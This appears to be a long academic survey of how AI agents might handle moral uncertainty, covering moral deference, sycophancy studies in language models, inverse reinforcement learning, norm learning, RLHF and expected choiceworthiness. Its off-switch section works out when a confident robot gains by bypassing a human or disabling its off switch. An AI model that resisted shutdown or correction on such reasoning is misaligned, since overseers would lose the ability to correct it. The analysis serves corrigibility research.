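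People do not seem to weigh reasons as heavily as the table suggests. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of people who received moral advice from language models. Advice with good reasons persuaded them no more than a bare verdict did, though bad reasons could make the advice less persuasive.

### The dispute over moral deference

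Many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing a moral claim purely because someone else said it. In an example that both Sliwa and Hills discuss, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is, and she believes the friend without thinking further. Few people would object if she had relied on her friend in the same way for a factual question, such as whether fish feel pain.

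Hills traces the puzzle to three assumptions: there is moral knowledge, testimony can pass it on, and gaining it is always acceptable. If all three are true, Eleanor has done nothing odd.

Rejecting the first assumption does not explain the oddity well. If nobody knew anything about morality, Eleanor should stop making moral judgements, but the usual complaint is that she should make up her own mind. Even without moral knowledge, testimony could pass on beliefs that are true or better justified.

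The second assumption is more vulnerable. Some moral knowledge is a skill, like knowing how to be kind without being patronising, and people rarely learn skills by being told, but Hills points out that much moral knowledge is not a skill. A better objection is that moral experts are hard to find. McGrath (2011) raises a related puzzle for moral realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring about geography. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that moral deference seems strange because the person deferred to is usually no better placed than the person deferring.

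Suppose that Eleanor starts from even odds on a moral question, and that her own reasoning and her friend's are each right 75 per cent of the time, independently. If they disagree, her credence in either answer should be 0.5, so she has no reason to replace her view with her friend's. If they agree, her credence in their shared answer should rise to 0.9. A peer's opinion is therefore useful evidence, even though it does not justify deference.

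Hills rejects the third assumption. Knowing that an act is wrong differs from understanding why. Understanding why requires being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, draw the moral conclusion from the reason, find the reason given the conclusion, and do the last two in similar but different cases. Testimony does not usually transmit these abilities. Without them, Hills argues, a right act lacks moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right may mean well, but he does not act for the reasons that make it right. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), explains the loss in terms of character instead. In Hills's summary, a belief taken on trust may remain unconnected to the person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. Howell allows that deferring could still be the right choice almost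 every time, if not deferring carries a greater risk of acting wrongly.

Sliwa denies that moral testimony poses a special problem and explains the troubling cases in other ways. Sam phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. It is alarming that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor's question is controversial, so a friend's answer is weak evidence, as one expert's opinion would be about whether a disputed Monet is authentic. In other cases, people ask for advice so that they have someone to blame.

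The point about controversy can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If 55 per cent of thoughtful people would say eating meat is wrong if it is wrong, and 45 per cent would say so if it isn't, the ratio is about 1.2. Eleanor should then have moved her credence from 0.5 to 0.55, but she moved it almost to 1.

Sliwa also describes a case where deference seems entirely sensible. Susan cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, and she suspects that loyalty is distorting her judgement. She asks someone outside the group, since thinking it over again herself could let the same bias back in. As for moral worth, testimony can include reasons, and asking a better judge out of a desire to do right is itself worthy. If Sam deserves less credit for the rescue than he might, Sliwa thinks the reason is his ignorance, not his phone call. Hills accepts that these factors explain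 part of the puzzle but thinks it is still disputed whether they explain all of it.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference by arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to someone more reliable sometimes does this, so it is sometimes morally required. Enoch grants that deference feels wrong, and suggests this is because moral emotions respond to the particular good or bad features of an act, which bare testimony does not reveal.

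This duty differs from maximising expected reward. Suppose that the adviser in Cake or Death is 70 per cent reliable and says "cake". If risk means the probability of acting wrongly, an agent following Enoch's rule should bake, which is wrong with probability 0.3. The optimal action in the POMDP is to kill, despite a 0.7 probability of acting wrongly, because three deaths earn three times as much if killing is right as a cake earns if baking is right. If the reward function penalised wrongful killing heavily enough, baking would be optimal there too.

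Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that both sides overreach, and shifts the question from how people form moral beliefs to how they sustain them. Suppose someone believes, purely on a friend's word, that hunting arctic foxes to extinction would be wrong. That seems tolerable today, but disappointing if the friend's word is still the only reason in twenty years. The same reliance would seem fine for a belief about how far the foxes range. Knutzen concludes that there is a standing presumption against moral deference, which urgency or a lack of ability can override. This fits the examples better than a general ban or a general licence, and it leaves Enoch's argument intact for anyone who has to act before she has time to think.

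### Which objections reach a machine

The objection from moral worth probably has the least force for a machine, because it assumes an agent that can deserve credit for its acts. Sparrow's *The Testimony Gap* (2025) takes the familiar argument that machines cannot be responsible for what they do and extends it to what they assert. If that is right, a robot cannot deserve credit in the first place, so it loses none by deferring.

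Sparrow holds, however, that a machine's assertions can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. So when a robot repeats the director's ruling to a nurse, the director or somebody else must accept responsibility for what it says. Sliwa worries about people who ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser. The same worry applies to companies, which might add a human adviser to a system mainly to have someone to blame.

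A robot that stored "lying to that man was right" as an isolated fact, without understanding why, would lack the ability Hills describes to handle similar cases, and would make mistakes at the front desk the next day. The hidden-state model partly solves this problem, because a verdict changes the agent's credence in hypotheses that cover other cases too. The list of hypotheses limits how well this works, and a bare verdict still leaves the refuge's robot unable to decide about the police officer.

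Howell worries that a person can believe that giving to the needy is right and not feel moved to do it. This worry mostly does not apply to the POMDP agent, because a change in its moral beliefs automatically changes its estimate of what is worth doing. Children should grow out of deference, but designers may prefer a machine to keep deferring so that people can correct it.

The objections about reliability apply in full. A machine that takes advice from millions of users needs to estimate how often they are right and how much they are repeating one another.

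### How language models respond to moral opinions

Users constantly give current language models moral testimony by sharing their moral views. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it shifts towards a view because the user holds it. But some shifts towards a user's view could be reasonable responses to evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these from sycophancy.

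They used three tasks: predicting how conversations would end, judging whether behaviour was culturally acceptable, and judging whether acts were moral. The moral task had 500 scenarios. In one example, Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, and the added evidence is that she supports three children and cannot take more days off. Each model estimated the probability that the act was moral under three conditions:

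- The prompt gave the evidence and nobody's opinion.
- A named third party believed that the act was moral because of the evidence.
- The user believed the same thing for the same reason.

The researchers also asked each model for its prior probability that the act was moral, and for the probability of the evidence if the act was moral and if it was not. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the answer that these estimates imply. If a model gives a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, its benchmark is 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67, so an answer of 0.8 has an error of 0.13. This method needs no answer key, but a model with terrible moral views could score perfectly because its answers are compared only with its own estimates.

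The table gives the results across all three tasks when the models gave a probability once. Shifts are changes in log-odds towards the stated opinion, and errors are root mean square distances from the benchmark.

| Model | Shift: no opinion to third party | Shift: third party to user | Error with no opinion | Change in error with user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.307 | +0.059 |
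| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.293 | +0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.454 | −0.032 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.257 | +0.016 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.197 | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.269 | +0.004 |

Every model shifted more for the user than for the third party, and each difference was statistically significant. If the logarithms are natural, the smallest shift would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 52 per cent, and the largest would raise it to about 76 per cent. The models are small or older, and the effect was already slight in two of them.

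Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' answers typically differed by 20 to 45 percentage points from what their own estimates implied. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by at most 6 points. Opinions generally increased the error when a model had already adjusted too much to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had adjusted too little. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason.

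The benchmark accounts for the evidence about Anna but not for the fact that somebody holds an opinion, so a model that correctly treated the opinion as testimony would also appear to make an error. Comparing the user with the third party avoids this problem only if the two are equally good judges. A user might know more about the case than a stranger does, or might be Anna. The first condition also tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, while the other two only report that someone believes it.

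Training Llama 3.2 1B to give answers closer to the benchmark reduced the extra shift for users but increased the shift for third parties. BayesSFT cut the extra shift for users from 1.163 to 0.120 and raised the third-party shift from about zero to 0.657. The model's answers then depended less on whether an opinion came from the user, but more on opinions in general. BayesDPO reduced the extra shift to 0.408 and raised the third-party shift to 0.294.

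*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, with answers on a seven-point scale. Models closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap to nearby opposing views, such as those two points away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when the gap was four or more points. Wang and Koch regard this as a bias, because a view's nearness to the model's own is not evidence for it. Some of the difference could be reasonable, because an agent unsure of an adviser's reliability should discount claims it finds very improbable. Wang and Koch found little sign of the pattern on factual questions, but they tested only 17.

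The researchers also tested whether the source of a view mattered by giving models a position they did not hold and attributing it to different sources. GPT-4o adopted the position 91 per cent of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer, 44 per cent when it was presented as the user's view and 17 per cent when it was presented as another AI's. The differences were much smaller in newer models, and GPT-5.4 accepted a fabricated earlier answer only 12 per cent of the time. An agent's own earlier answer provides little independent evidence because it came from the same reasoning, and in this test the model had never given that answer.

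In the last experiment, a model was given arguments by three peers, all copies of itself with assigned positions, so their agreement was almost worthless as independent evidence. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them. Five stronger models held firm when two of the three peers disagreed, and some gave way only when all three did. Three of the five were more confident when one peer agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed, a pattern that no sensible weighting of independent advisers would produce.

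Telling a model to resist users can also go wrong. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured how six models responded when a user's wording took a stance for granted without adding any argument or fact. Telling the models not to be sycophantic made Llama agree more, and it made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree, as if the user's opinion were evidence for the opposite view. The paper notes that a model could score well on its measure by ignoring users completely, but such a model could not learn from them.

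What a model says can change even when the verdict it would give separately does not. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' separate verdicts on people's conduct with their replies to those people, and found significant differences for every model. The replies were more agreeable or avoided taking a side. In the POMDP, the fault may lie in the choice of action rather than in the belief, in which case a better likelihood ratio would not fix it.

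*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked the problem through training, using forum posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told that they had. The base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, validated these users in 14 per cent of its usable replies, though only about a third of its replies were usable. The rate fell to 5 per cent after mid-training, rose to 62 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and was 53 per cent in the final model. Most of the increase therefore came before the model learned from people's preferences between answers.

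## Learning from examples, choices and corrections

People reveal their values in what they do as well as what they say. The staff of the women's refuge may never state a rule about lying, but the robot can watch how they answer the door, what they object to and when they overrule it. To learn from this, the robot needs an observation model that covers behaviour as well as advice.

### What one choice reveals

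Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and works back to a reward function that would explain it. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probability for each one instead of picking a winner. They assume that the person follows a fixed policy and tries to maximise her total reward, but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she takes action a in state s is proportional to

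exp(α × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a and then acts as well as possible. This is the noisily rational model of choice. When α is 0 she chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably she picks the best action.

Suppose that a member of staff meets the man who is looking for his former wife, and refuses to answer him. As before, lying is worth −w, refusing −30 and telling the truth −80. The robot thinks it equally likely that w is 5 or 50, and α is 0.05. The probability that she refuses is then

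e^−1.5 / (e^−0.25 + e^−1.5 + e^−4) = 0.22 if w is 5, and

e^−1.5 / (e^−2.5 + e^−1.5 + e^−4) = 0.69 if w is 50.

Bayes' rule raises the robot's credence that w is 50 from 0.5 to 0.69 / 0.91, or about 0.76. If she had told the man the truth, the credence would have risen by the same amount, because w affects only the value of lying, so the robot learns only that she did not lie. The same refusal raises the credence to 0.54 if α is 0.01 and to 0.99 if α is 0.2, so a robot that overestimates how carefully people choose will infer too much from each choice.

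Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent that will get no more evidence about the reward function can use the average reward function instead of the whole distribution and decide equally well. Here the average w is about 39, so the robot would refuse. An agent that can still ask or watch needs the whole distribution, because the average does not show how another observation could change its decision.

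### How people weigh one another's interests

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use the same model of choice to explain how children might learn what weight to give other people's interests. In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The weights come from six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards friends who return favours) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). Someone might put 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on her in-group and 0.1 on all people. A brother in her group falls under the last three and gets 0.6, while an outsider gets 0.1, so she would count a benefit to her brother six times as much as the same benefit to an outsider.

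Because the learner estimates weights on principles rather than on individuals, one decision about a cousin is evidence about how the person would treat a relative the learner has no data about. The learner also gives higher probability to similar weights within a group, so evidence about one member informs its estimates for the others.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, each with different people and amounts at stake, and nearly all made by its own kin and group. It soon recovered the weights of those agents but remained very unsure about the other group. It identified the cooperative community quickly and individual friendships more slowly, with more errors. The simulated agents chose in the way the learner assumed, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but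 not whether children learn this way.

A learner that knows other people's values must still decide which values to adopt. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two processes for this. In external alignment, the learner moves its weights towards those of people it already cares about, starting with a caregiver. In internal alignment, it changes its weights to fit its attachments. For example, a learner who favours its own group might come to love someone who belongs neither to that group nor to the cooperative community. It can then make its principles fit its feelings only by putting more weight on all people. Hatred has the opposite effect and can narrow impartial values. This is a plausible account of how people change, but an agent in the hidden-state model would have to treat an attachment as evidence. It would need the probability of the attachment under each moral hypothesis, which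 the account does not provide.

### Rules from a few examples

Parents often teach rules by pointing out violations, but they seldom explain how far a rule extends. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that learners work this out using the size principle, under which the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples is the most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, always getting less than 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely to do so as a ten-sided one. Similarly, if every example of a violation is someone causing a bad outcome, the size principle favors "do not cause it" over the broader "do not cause it or let it happen".

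Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome was enough in the earlier experiments for people to adopt the narrow reading, that the rule forbids only causing the outcome. They suggest that people expect new rules to be narrow because most rules they have already learned are. In their own study, participants first learned three rules of one kind. Those whose rules had also forbidden letting an outcome happen were more likely to read a new rule that way. In Bayesian terms, learning the old rules had changed their prior for the new one.

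Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island shared by two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each people wore a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one people, as breaking a rule. If 20 of the 100 islanders are Glerks, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. A random violation is certain to involve a Glerk if the rule covers only Glerks, but has a 1 in 5 chance if it covers everyone. Four Glerks in a row therefore multiply the odds that the rule covers only Glerks by 5⁴ = 625. The table compares the participants' decisions with what even prior odds and random sampling would imply. Its last two columns leave out the 12 per cent of answers across the experiment that fitted no clear rule.

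| Sampled people's share of the island | Implied credence in the narrow rule | Applied the rule to the sampled people only | Applied the rule to everyone, even a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 54% | 24% |
| 50% | 94% | 45% | 37% |
| 80% | 71% | 43% | 44% |

The answers moved in the predicted direction, but far less than the calculation implies. In their own analysis, Partington and colleagues also found that people inferred broad rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian would. Participants may have started with a prior favouring broad rules, or may not have treated the four examples as a random sample. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the proportions into account, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule broadly whatever the proportions.

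Examples also leave gaps, so an agent that learns from them needs a default for acts they don't cover. In experiments reported in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who had learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and people who had learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. The inference that an act was allowed was weaker if the act might do harm. A robot trained only on reprimands could likewise conclude that any act it hasn't been reprimanded for is allowed.

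May's main objection is that the learner relies on what parents or society call a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. The method learns a community's rules whether they are good or bad.

The same limit applies to the learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024). It receives no labels. It watches three experienced agents gather apples beside a river and assumes that they share some set of norms. When an agent gives up a reward for no other apparent reason, a norm becomes a more likely explanation. Of 68 candidate norms, the experienced agents followed five, including a duty on cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The learner picked up most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits from punishment needed millions.

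The learner also learned many norms that did not exist. By the end of a run it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. It accepted roughly four real norms and nine false ones. In some runs it decided that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the river was cleaned so regularly that the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions. It gave a credence of only 0.4 to a real duty to pay the cleaner, which the agents often failed to fulfil because they had to chase the cleaner first. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learners and no established norms, the learners came to agree on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

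### Values and mistakes look the same

Every method so far assumes something about how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour cannot supply this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. If a member of staff never lies, there are at least three explanations:

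- She values honesty and chooses well.
- She values lying, and always picks the option that is worst by her own standard.
- She values nothing and refuses to lie out of habit.

All three predict everything she does equally well. The noisily rational model has the same ambiguity, since in a single choice, reversing the sign of α and of every reward leaves each probability unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. More observation would not help, because their result holds even when the agent can predict perfectly what the person will do. The agent also cannot guarantee a small loss, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

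Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that choosing the simplest theory does not identify a person's values either. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. An account in which the person is rewarded for whatever she does is shorter than a realistic one, which has to describe her biases. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and they assume a "reasonable" one. A language could make the realistic account the shortest, but its designer would have built the missing assumption into it.

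They reply that designers must add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or reasoning that observation cannot establish. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Other researchers have specified particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with a person's preferences. This approach is reasonable, and setting α to 0.05 at the refuge was a crude version of it. Asking people what they value also requires an assumption, because a statement is behaviour too and the agent must assume that speakers usually mean what they say.

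### What people do and what they think right

If the agent knew exactly how people reason, it could infer what they want, but people often want things they believe are wrong, or are too frightened to do what they believe is right.

A nurse sees a colleague make a dangerous mistake and says nothing. The agent thinks it equally likely that reporting the mistake has a moral value of 0 or 8 for her. Reporting would also damage her career, which she rates at −10. With α at 0.5, she stays silent with probability 0.99 if the moral value is 0 and 0.73 if it is 8. Her silence therefore lowers the agent's credence in the higher value only from 0.5 to 0.42. An agent that overlooked the risk to her career would lower it to 0.03 and conclude that nurses see nothing wrong with covering up mistakes. If she reports the mistake despite the risk, the credence rises to 0.98. People's actions are much better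 evidence of their moral values when they go against their own interests.

Designers can also collect judgements about cases in which the person judging has nothing to gain. In some of the decisions that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated, the agent chooses between the welfare of two other people, and their model gives self-interest its own weight. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied a related model to people's judgements with autonomous vehicles in mind. People making such judgements are not tempted by self-interest, but they can still be sincerely wrong, so May's worry remains.

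### When people overrule the agent

A correction is also a choice, and an agent can learn from it in the same way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but does not know how good it would be for a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

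Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains from leaving the switch alone for the same reason that the agent in Cake or Death gains from asking. If she errs with probability ε, waiting is worth

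0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε,

which is more than 2 only if she errs less than 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise the robot does better by bypassing her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the person's decision must depend on how good the action is. If lightning were equally likely to cut the power whether the action was good or bad, the robot would have no reason to expose itself to the lightning. A shutdown by a person, however, is evidence that the action was bad. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, the robot's credence that the action was good should fall from 0.6 to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, when she switches it off. The action then has an expected value of −4.5, so the robot should agree with her.

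A more confident robot would not, because the same shutdown lowers a credence of 0.95 only to 0.83, and the action still looks worth 6.5. Since the robot can foresee that it would regard a shutdown as a mistake, it has a reason to prevent one. In general, if the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − ε) and acting is worth 20p − 10. When p is above one half, the robot should wait only if ε, the person's chance of error, is below 1 − p, the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong.

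| Credence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and it will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, under several models of imperfect human judgement, a robot without uncertainty disables its off switch.

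Sometimes that is the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child a shut-off button. Human errors in their model also do less harm than errors made at a fixed rate, because the person errs more often when less is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she errs 27 per cent of the time about an action worth +10 or −10, and 48 per cent of the time about one worth +1 or −1.

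Deference can fail even when the person judges well, if the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose that the action is good only 40 per cent of the time and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 3 and acting −2. A robot with a credence of 0.95 that the action is good calculates 8.5 for waiting and 9 for acting, so it acts. The robot can also misjudge the person's reliability. If it correctly gives the action a credence of 0.6 but believes she is right only half the time, it values waiting at 1 and acting at 2, so it also acts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's finding that an agent with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence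 justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

The robot may have sources of information other than the person. In the original case, waiting is worth 5 if she errs 10 per cent of the time, but a robot that could disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action was good and only then decide would expect 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that their result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. If the robot is instead trying to do what is right, ε must also include the cases in which she knows exactly what she wants but what she wants is wrong.

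### How developers train language models

Developers mostly train language models on people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, call the dominant approach, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to give each answer a number. The probability that a person prefers an answer scored r₁ to one scored r₂ is

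1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

which is the noisily rational model with two options. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer a frank answer about a friend's misconduct and 40 per cent prefer a tactful one. The reward model fits this with a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers' rewards. The gap would be the same if every rater were torn, or if 60 per cent firmly held one moral view and 40 per cent firmly held another. Training can then exaggerate the preference for frankness. The penalty for departing from the original model works like the pull of the default policy in Liang and colleagues' planner. The best policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.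 If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely at first, the trained model gives the frank one 98 per cent of the time. A robot that kept separate moral hypotheses could still give the other view some credence, and would then have a reason to ask.

Some developers write principles down instead. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point to Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against principles stated in ordinary words. Words are more flexible than a score, but a list of principles doesn't include the probability that one of them is mistaken. *MoralReason* (2025) trains agents on three ethical frameworks (utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics). Its reward depends partly on keywords in the agent's reasoning, so agents are trained to match the frameworks rather than to assign a credence to each.

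Developers can also teach deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that a system could learn to accept correction if its training rewarded deference and penalised avoiding shutdown. Such a system would not need the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires, but it would defer because of its training rather than because it had worked out that it might be wrong.

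Several recent projects try to represent uncertainty in the reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that most reward models still give a single estimate. The usual alternative is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compared such methods and found that the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered most. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates ambiguity in people's preferences from the model's own ignorance. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a hidden variable and infers a distribution over it from a few demonstrations.

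Hahami and colleagues ask what a language model should do with such a distribution. They propose replacing the average reward with

−β × ln E[exp(−r/β)],

which lowers an answer's score when the possible rewards differ. Suppose that eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 1.2, so by that measure it beats a dull answer that all ten score at 0.5. With β at 1, the formula gives the disputed answer −0.46 and leaves the dull one at 0.5. A very large β brings back the average, and a β near zero gives the lowest of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, which raises the scores of uncertain answers. The caution is therefore something designers choose, and it does not follow from being uncertain.

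In all of this work, the uncertainty is about how people would rate an answer. Ten reward models trained on the same comparisons can agree because they share a bias, and the measured uncertainty will then be low. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) comes closest to the agent that asks before it bakes or kills, because its method uses uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people. But the method asks people during training, and only which of two answers they prefer.

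## Weighing theories that measure value on different scales

An agent that has learned all it can from advice and example may still be unsure which moral standard is correct. To act, it has to compare a gain under one standard with a loss under another, so both need the same unit. In Cake or Death, an agent thinks baking a cake and killing three people are equally likely to be right, and it has nobody to ask. It kills, because killing earns 3 if right and baking earns only 1 if right. The problem's designers chose those numbers. The standards themselves don't determine how bad it is to withhold a cake if baking is right, compared with how bad it is to spare someone if killing is right.

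Suppose the designers multiply every score under the baking standard by a positive number k. That standard still recommends the same act in every situation, including gambles. But if the agent considers the two standards equally likely, baking has an expected score of 0.5k and killing has one of 1.5, so the agent bakes if k is above 3 and kills if k is below 3.

If the companion is free to consult and never wrong, the unit makes no difference to what the agent does, because asking is worth 0.5k + 1.5, which is more than either act for any positive k. The unit matters when advice is unreliable. After an adviser who is right with probability q says "cake", the agent bakes only if kq is greater than 3(1 − q). Cutting k from 1 to 0.1 raises the reliability the adviser needs from 75 per cent to about 97 per cent. The adviser's answer changes the agent's credences by the same amount in both cases,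 since Bayes' rule does not use the scores.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The agent is following a rule that philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option a, it calculates

Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(a),

where Cᵢ is its credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is how choiceworthy the option is according to that theory. It then picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule and depart from it when the theories provide too little information to calculate an average.

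Many theories measure value only on an interval scale, which fixes the ratios between differences but leaves the zero and the unit open. For example, a temperature rise of 10 degrees is twice a rise of 5 on any thermometer, but the size of a degree depends on whether the thermometer uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. Similarly, W and kW + c represent the same theory for any positive k and any c. Adding c doesn't affect how the options rank, because it changes every option's total equally, but multiplying by k gives the theory more or less influence.

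Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated the problem with a runaway trolley heading for X people, which the agent can divert towards one person by flipping a switch. The utilitarian theory subtracts a point for each person harmed, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing −X. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing 0. If five people are on the track, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. If switching scores −10 under the deontological theory instead, that theory still recommends the same option in every case, but the threshold rises to 10/14, or about 0.71.

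Some pairs of theories share a value that can set a common unit for comparing them. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine, is unsure whether chimpanzee welfare counts, but both of her theories count human welfare, so she can give it the same weight in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common ground approach and notes that it helps little in comparing a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one, because the two may share no such value.

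Other philosophers suppose that every moral theory assigns scores on a single universal scale. In that case, deontology and a version of deontology with every score multiplied by ten are rival hypotheses, and the agent needs a credence in each. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish them, because an adviser certain of either one would give the same advice.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people what an agent should do under moral uncertainty and working out a common scale from their answers. Suppose someone with even credences in the two trolley theories says the agent should switch to save five people. If she is maximising expected choiceworthiness, she must score switching above −4 under the deontological theory. Enough answers like this would give designers a number to use, but that number would measure how people trade the theories off, which they might do badly.

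### When a small credence decides

A theory with very large scores can determine an agent's choice even when the agent gives it almost no credence. This is the problem of fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an earlier version of the firefighting robot. The robot has time to attend to only one of two burning rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside.

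The utilitarian theory scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, since the robot can expect to save two people on the left and one on the right. The deontological theory includes a strict duty to rescue a person in plain danger, so it scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one. The expected choiceworthiness of the left room is

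0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99,

and that of the right room is −11.98, so the robot goes right. It would do so for any credence in the deontological theory above 1 in 9,001.

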